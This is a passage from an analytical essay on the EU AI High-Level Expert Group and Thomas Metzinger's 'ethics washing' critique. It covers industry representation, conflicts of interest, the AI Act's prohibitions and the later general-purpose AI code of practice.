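Among the uses that the Act covers, its rule on facial recognition is the furthest from what Metzinger and Bergmann wanted. It prohibits only real-time identification by police in public spaces, and member states can permit the Act's exceptions by national law, normally with approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use. MIT Technology Review reported that a leaked draft of the White Paper had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published version only called for a "broad European debate". In this case a call for debate did replace a proposed rule, but the change happened inside the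 Commission, ten months after the guidelines. The same article quotes Veale as saying that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic.

The red line on disguise would forbid machines to pass as human. That is much the same as requiring that people learn they are dealing with a machine, so the duty to disclose, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers most of the red line.

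The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had noticed that the White Paper did not cover weapons and wondered whether the arms industry had intervened. They offered no evidence, and a more ordinary explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Still, the omission was not due to a lack of political support, since the European Parliament had passed its 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47.

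The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments kept every existing prohibition and added two, on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and on using it to make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. But the amendments also postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to December 2027. These systems include most remote biometric identification that the Act does not ban, so part of what replaced the red line on facial recognition does not yet apply. This is the best-documented postponement of binding rules in this history. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that are to check compliance were not ready, which had nothing to do with ethics.

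Violating a prohibition can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its turnover. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no known formal enforcement over a prohibited practice as of April 2026, so it is too early to judge how much the bans achieve in practice.

### Did the guidelines lead to the Act?

That the law came after the guidelines shows that they did not prevent it. Whether they helped to produce it is less clear.

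The guidelines' influence is easiest to see in the wording of the AI Act. A recital in the preamble, which explains the law but imposes no duties, cites the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements. Several of these, such as human oversight, robustness and data governance, reappear in the Act as binding duties for high-risk systems. To this extent, Access Now was right when it predicted in April 2019 that moving from voluntary principles to regulation would be easier because the group had based its principles on fundamental rights.

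The guidelines had much less influence on whether there would be a law at all, or whether it would contain prohibitions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace the proposal to von der Leyen's announcement, as the Commission itself does, and much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. The prohibitions are closer to the group's abandoned red lines and the June recommendations than to anything in the final guidelines. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh report that the Commission developed the White Paper without any direct input from the group, that it did not send the members a copy, and that they read about it in the press.

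Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". If the Commission paid so little attention to the group, the guidelines deserve only modest credit for the law and can hardly have delayed it much. The complaint fits bluewashing better than it fits the charge of delaying law, since a powerless advisory group can make its sponsor look ethical without affecting legislation. Floridi's definition of bluewashing mentions advisory groups that "may be powerless or insufficiently critical", although he does not apply it to the group he belonged to.

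### "Ethics bashing" and Metzinger's defence

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies engage in ethics washing but warns that condemning it can turn into contempt for ethics as such. Critics who engage in this "ethics bashing" equate ethics with ethics boards and corporate principles, then dismiss moral philosophy as a façade, a rival to democratic politics, or ivory-tower talk. Bietti answers that ethics is a way of inquiring, and that people need it to judge between policies, including the choice between self-regulation and law. The claim that a law would be better than voluntary guidelines is itself a moral judgement.

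This is a good objection to some uses of the phrase, but it doesn't fit Metzinger well. His remark about ethics debates as decoration sounds like the first of these errors, but in his slides he proposed more philosophy. He wanted the EU to spend 12.5% of its AI investment on a European ethics hub and a teaching network across universities. He and Coeckelbergh, also a philosopher, later defended the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. Both may have overestimated the need for philosophers, but they did not think ethics was worthless.

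Metzinger's suspicion of delay was reasonable on the evidence he had in April 2019, even though later events mostly went against it. He had seen the work on legislation interrupted and the red lines deleted, and the Commission had given no public sign that a law was coming. The AI Act also does not refute his essay as a whole, since he had looked to the new Commission for red lines and it went on to propose some.

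Metzinger's criticism may even have made the group more willing to recommend a ban. At least one member, Hasselbalch, had the charge of ethics washing in mind when the group published its June recommendations, since she answers it in the same article that presents them. But nobody has shown that the criticism had this effect, and Hasselbalch instead says she raised the critical concerns herself near the end of the drafting.

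## Industry seats: does an advisory body restrain companies or lend them legitimacy?

Metzinger's essay also implies a more general argument, which would apply to any advisory body with many industry members. He never sets it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies hold many of the seats in a body that advises on rules for those same companies.
2. They use the seats to remove the limits that would cost them most.
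3. The body has official standing, so people take the weakened text for the judgement of independent experts.
4. The companies therefore gain legitimacy and give up little for it.

### Who held the seats

The first premise can be checked by counting members, but the published counts differ. On his slides, Metzinger counted 52 members, with 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. AlgorithmWatch also counted 23 from companies, but added the trade associations to reach 26, half the group. Three years later, EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported 26 business representatives among 56 members.

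| Count | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, March 2019 | 23 (companies only) | 19 | 10 | no separate figure | 52 |
| AlgorithmWatch, April 2019 | 26 (with trade associations) | no figure | 10 | no figure | 52 |
| EUobserver, April 2022 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |

Metzinger's three figures add up to 52, so he must have put the trade associations in one of the other categories, presumably civil society. Without them, seven civil-society members remain, which is close to EUobserver's six. AlgorithmWatch's figure of ten consumer and civil rights organisations is therefore probably too high. EUobserver doesn't explain why its total has four more members, but it may have included replacements, since the European Trade Union Confederation joined only when a subsidiary union withdrew to make room for it. On any of these counts, business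 had between 44% and 50% of the seats.

Metzinger's slide refers to "only 4 philosophers", while AlgorithmWatch refers to four experts in ethics. Not all philosophers specialize in ethics (Metzinger himself is best known for his work on consciousness), and neither source names its four.

The counts also don't show overlaps. Pachl, the consumer representative, told AlgorithmWatch that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by DigitalEurope, and by the group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

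A Commission spokesperson defended the group's makeup to EUobserver by citing its members' broad expertise, diverse views, and geographical and gender balance. The spokesperson said there were few ethicists because the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics", which is a reasonable answer for the policy recommendations but a poor one for the ethics guidelines. Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope also called the group "very diverse". But a group can be diverse in nationality, gender and profession and still be half business. EUobserver also reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission had first planned for more civil-society experts and fewer corporate ones, so it evidently thought a different mix would work.

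### Do seats decide the text?

The second premise gives too much weight to the number of seats. The group worked by consensus, so a few determined members could block a passage. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed. Four companies could have made that threat as effectively as 26. Two academics reportedly made a similar threat over long-term risks.

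When a group decides by consensus, the number of seats each side holds matters less than which side can do without an agreement. A company that dislikes a red line loses nothing when the group drops it, while a philosopher who wants the red line has to accept a text without it or risk having no text at all. This favours whoever wants fewer limits, and would do so even if industry had only ten seats. Extra seats do help industry in other ways, for example by giving it more people to draft and discuss a passage.

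Industry did not always get its way. According to EUobserver, Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text, and other members refused. Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna said there was nothing wrong with the guidelines, but that Google's conduct had made people angry. The group also decided against using Google Docs for its drafts. These are small matters, but they show that members could refuse one of the largest companies represented. The June 2019 call to ban mass scoring is a more important example, although Pachl, one of the drafters, called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

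*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, defining "regulatory capture" as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry influence has brought about. By this definition, a large number of industry seats is not capture in itself, and neither is a bad policy that companies had no hand in. Of the 17 experts on AI policy in the United States interviewed for the paper, 15 said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means steering a discussion towards some problems and away from others, and 13 named direct advocacy. The loss of the red lines fits the description of agenda-setting fairly well, since it shifted the discussion from prohibitions to concerns.

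### Academics with industry funding

EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil-society members belonged to institutions, including the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, that had funding ties to large technology companies. If the academics depended on technology companies, industry's real share of the group was more than half.

Two members had closer ties to technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, and in a paper on AI principles published while he was in the group, he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020. He was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank whose corporate members, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, paid €15,000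 a year.

Neither man saw a conflict of interest. Floridi said he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had no part in selecting him for the chair and never interfered in his work, and that he acted in the group as an independent member.

In their replies, Floridi and Renda both address whether money changed their views. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that money can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies fund. The friendlier view then becomes overrepresented among the experts whom governments consult, which could happen even if Floridi and Renda are entirely sincere.

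A company's tie to a whole university is weak evidence about any one professor. Köszegi's university is on EUobserver's list, but she was among Google's critics in the group. Access Now pushed for red lines even though it also takes money from technology companies.

Outsiders cannot check what the members disclosed. Members the Commission appointed in a personal capacity had to be independent and free of conflicts of interest, but the Commission refused EUobserver's request for their declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. It is unclear whether the Commission verified the declarations. This secrecy is harder to defend than the mix of members, because the Commission could have published a list of funders without changing the group's work.

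### Did the official standing mislead anyone?

The EU's digital commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, called the guidelines "a solid foundation based on EU values", the kind of endorsement the third premise predicts. But Metzinger published his essay within a day, and other academics soon took it up.

Haggstrom endorsed the charge on 9 April. In May, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, cited Metzinger's experience in the journal Nature. According to the extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Benkler accepted that companies' input is "essential" but objected to their power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. His targets included an American research programme on AI fairness that Amazon co-funded. Amazon had no part in choosing the projects but could ask for updates and kept a royalty-free licence to the results, according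 to the WIRED article that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted.

Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, also cites the essay, but criticises the group's second report. He faults its framing and the representation and expertise behind it, and says it fails to acknowledge the power and infrastructure that the information economy depends on. This criticism goes beyond who sat on the group, because even a balanced group could have overlooked the same things.

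Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls Metzinger's story a "particularly striking account of ethics-washing in action". He compares the removal of the red lines to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists met to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants presented what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could handle. The comparison only partly fits, because the biologists ran their own meeting to keep outside regulators away, whereas the Commission convened the AI HLEG, and its members argued about the red lines for months before dropping them. Green also writes that industry representatives removed the red lines, but he doesn't mention the other members who, by Metzinger's account, wanted them gone.

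These reactions show that the essay persuaded people, but they do not independently confirm it. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on the text, and the others relied on what Metzinger had published.

They do count against the third premise, at least for specialists, who soon stopped seeing the guidelines as neutral expertise. The Commission did not defer to the guidelines either. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the seven requirements in its 2021 proposal and dismissed environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". The legislators also prohibited several practices, so they evidently did not conclude from the guidelines' lack of red lines that Europe needed none. The guidelines may have reassured the wider public more, but that is harder to know.

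### Reasons to include companies

Companies often know things about their systems that nobody else does. In a case study of the AI HLEG, Palladino (2021) argues that expert communities matter for digital rights because they have the technical expertise and commitment to create standards across borders. Wei and colleagues worry about capture but still call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable". For instance, a rule requiring a full explanation of every AI decision is useless if no engineer can provide one, and company engineers may be the first to know.

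A second reason to give companies seats is that they were free to ignore the guidelines, and they are presumably more likely to use an assessment list they helped to write. Agreement across business, unions and universities also makes a text harder for any of them to disown. Finally, companies can warn a group about rules that would drive research abroad. Metzinger himself called this "a good argument" in his interview with Forschung & Lehre, although he also complained about companies that openly threaten to leave.

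These are good reasons to listen to companies, but weaker reasons to let them decide. An engineer can tell a committee how accurately software recognises faces without having a say in whether the police should use it. The point about uptake also applies mainly to voluntary texts, since companies must obey a law whether or not they helped write it. The Commission asked the same 52 people for both voluntary guidance and advice on legislation, and the case for giving industry seats is much stronger for the first task than for the second.

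There is also some evidence that sitting together does not change companies much. Green recounts that in 2020 Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others had founded. Access Now said it had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

### Signing, staying and the "fig leaf"

Metzinger signed the guidelines, attacked them in a newspaper and stayed in the group until 2020. These actions were consistent, since he thought the guidelines were worth having and on his slides called them "an excellent first step" towards a second phase of discussion. The second report was still to come, and by staying he could press for professorships in AI ethics, which the group did recommend. Journalists also had more reason to quote him as a member than as an outsider. But his signature helped the Commission present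 a text without any formal dissent, and so added to the legitimacy he was complaining about.

A year later, in the article that called the group's ethicists a fig leaf, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised parts of the Commission's White Paper, above all mandatory checks on AI systems before sale and the recognition that AI can harm people's mental health. But they objected that the checks would cover only "high-risk" sectors, and feared this distinction could become a "Trojan horse" for everything else. They suspected the Commission of being tough on public sectors such as health while leaving private companies alone, and summed up its attitude as "Either ethics gets done by industry, or there will be no ethics at all!"

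In his 2019 essay, Metzinger blamed industry for overpowering the ethicists inside the group. He and Coeckelbergh based their 2020 fig-leaf verdict on a different complaint, that the Commission had ignored the whole group, including its industry members (though companies have other ways of reaching the Commission). If the second complaint is right, a better mix of members would not have helped much, because the Commission could have ignored a group of 52 philosophers too.

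### A later test: the code of practice

The obvious remedy for industry's influence is to have independent people write the rules. The Commission tried this with the code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could comment (Euronews, 2025).

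Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded that the companies had won anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that companies developing the models had their own workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organisations did not. In the large meetings, those organisations had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

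The campaigners also obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that companies should no longer have to check for the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". In the third draft, the chairs moved this risk to a list for "potential consideration". This is better evidence of influence than Microsoft's comment on the 2018 draft, because the companies asked for the change before the chairs made it. But it isn't proof, because the AI Act ties "systemic" risks to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and the chairs may have decided for themselves that discrimination did not fit.

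The Commission had not replied to the campaigners' questions when they published their report. The nearest thing to a defence in it comes from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, who said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" because the Commission had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the companies direct access. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned that the code risked making unnecessary and overly prescriptive rules. Complaints from both sides don't show that the process was balanced, since each side had a reason to complain whatever happened. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in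 *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access towards the end of the process.

The companies' power came from their ability to refuse to sign the code, not from seats. Independent drafters can resist a company's arguments, but the code is voluntary and can't succeed unless companies sign it. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A civil-society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters had to give them enough to get them to sign. The threat to walk away from the AI HLEG worked in much the same way.

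Civil-society groups faced Metzinger's dilemma too. Reporters Without Borders withdrew. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though one representative said their presence allowed the Commission to "rubber stamp" the result.

### Possible remedies

The AI Act separates two roles that the AI HLEG combined. It creates an advisory forum for interested parties and a scientific panel whose experts must be independent of AI providers. (The Digital Constitutionalism Network announced in 2026 that Palladino had joined the forum.) This separation keeps the companies' knowledge available without giving them a veto over the panel's advice. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to exclude every expert with a conflict of interest instead of "managing" the conflicts,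 and suggested that those experts could join the forum. It was confident that the Commission would find enough independent academics, although it quoted an American official's remark that truly neutral ones are increasingly rare.

Limits on industry seats matter most where a text has legal consequences. Only 9% of the members of the committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act come from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Corporate experts make up 56% of the corresponding national body in France and 58% of the one in the Netherlands.

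Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy, but the Commission still has trouble with it. The consultants it hired for the code of practice included CEPS, Renda's think tank, and Wavestone, which won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the drafting. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In June 2026, von der Leyen drew similar criticism for choosing Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI (Haeck 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). By November the Ombudsman was looking into whether the Commission had followed its conflict-of-interest rules, Milanović (2026) reported in the Serbian daily Politika. Disclosure helps people judge experts who appear independent, but it does little about open interests, since everyone already knew whom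 Bonefeld-Dahl represented.

Members of the AI HLEG could write a dissenting opinion, but none did. A stronger rule would require the group to publish who objected to each disputed passage. The group came close to this in December 2018, when it reported its disagreements in the draft but gave no names. Publishing names would make it harder to present a compromise as a shared expert judgement, and it would have shown who opposed the red lines. But people find it harder to give up a position they have taken in public, so the group might agree on less.

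**University ethics centres.** In a speech reported by Times Higher Education, Metzinger said he wanted to move the debate to "a more neutral and serious academic platform". He proposed an ethics hub and a university network, where experts could go on revising the guidelines with less influence from industry. He asked for 12.5%, which would be €2.5 billion if he meant a share of the €20 billion that AlgorithmWatch says the EU had announced. Benkler also wanted public money for independent research. At the same conference, the Manchester data scientist Magnus Rattray said it would be better if technology companies paid tax and governments funded such centres.

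Public funding would address Abdalla's worry about self-selection, since critics of the industry could apply for funding elsewhere. But the plan would send a lot of money to Metzinger's own profession, and academics disagree about red lines and long-term risks, as the group did. The Commission could also ignore the new centres as it ignored the group, unless it had to explain publicly why it rejected their advice.
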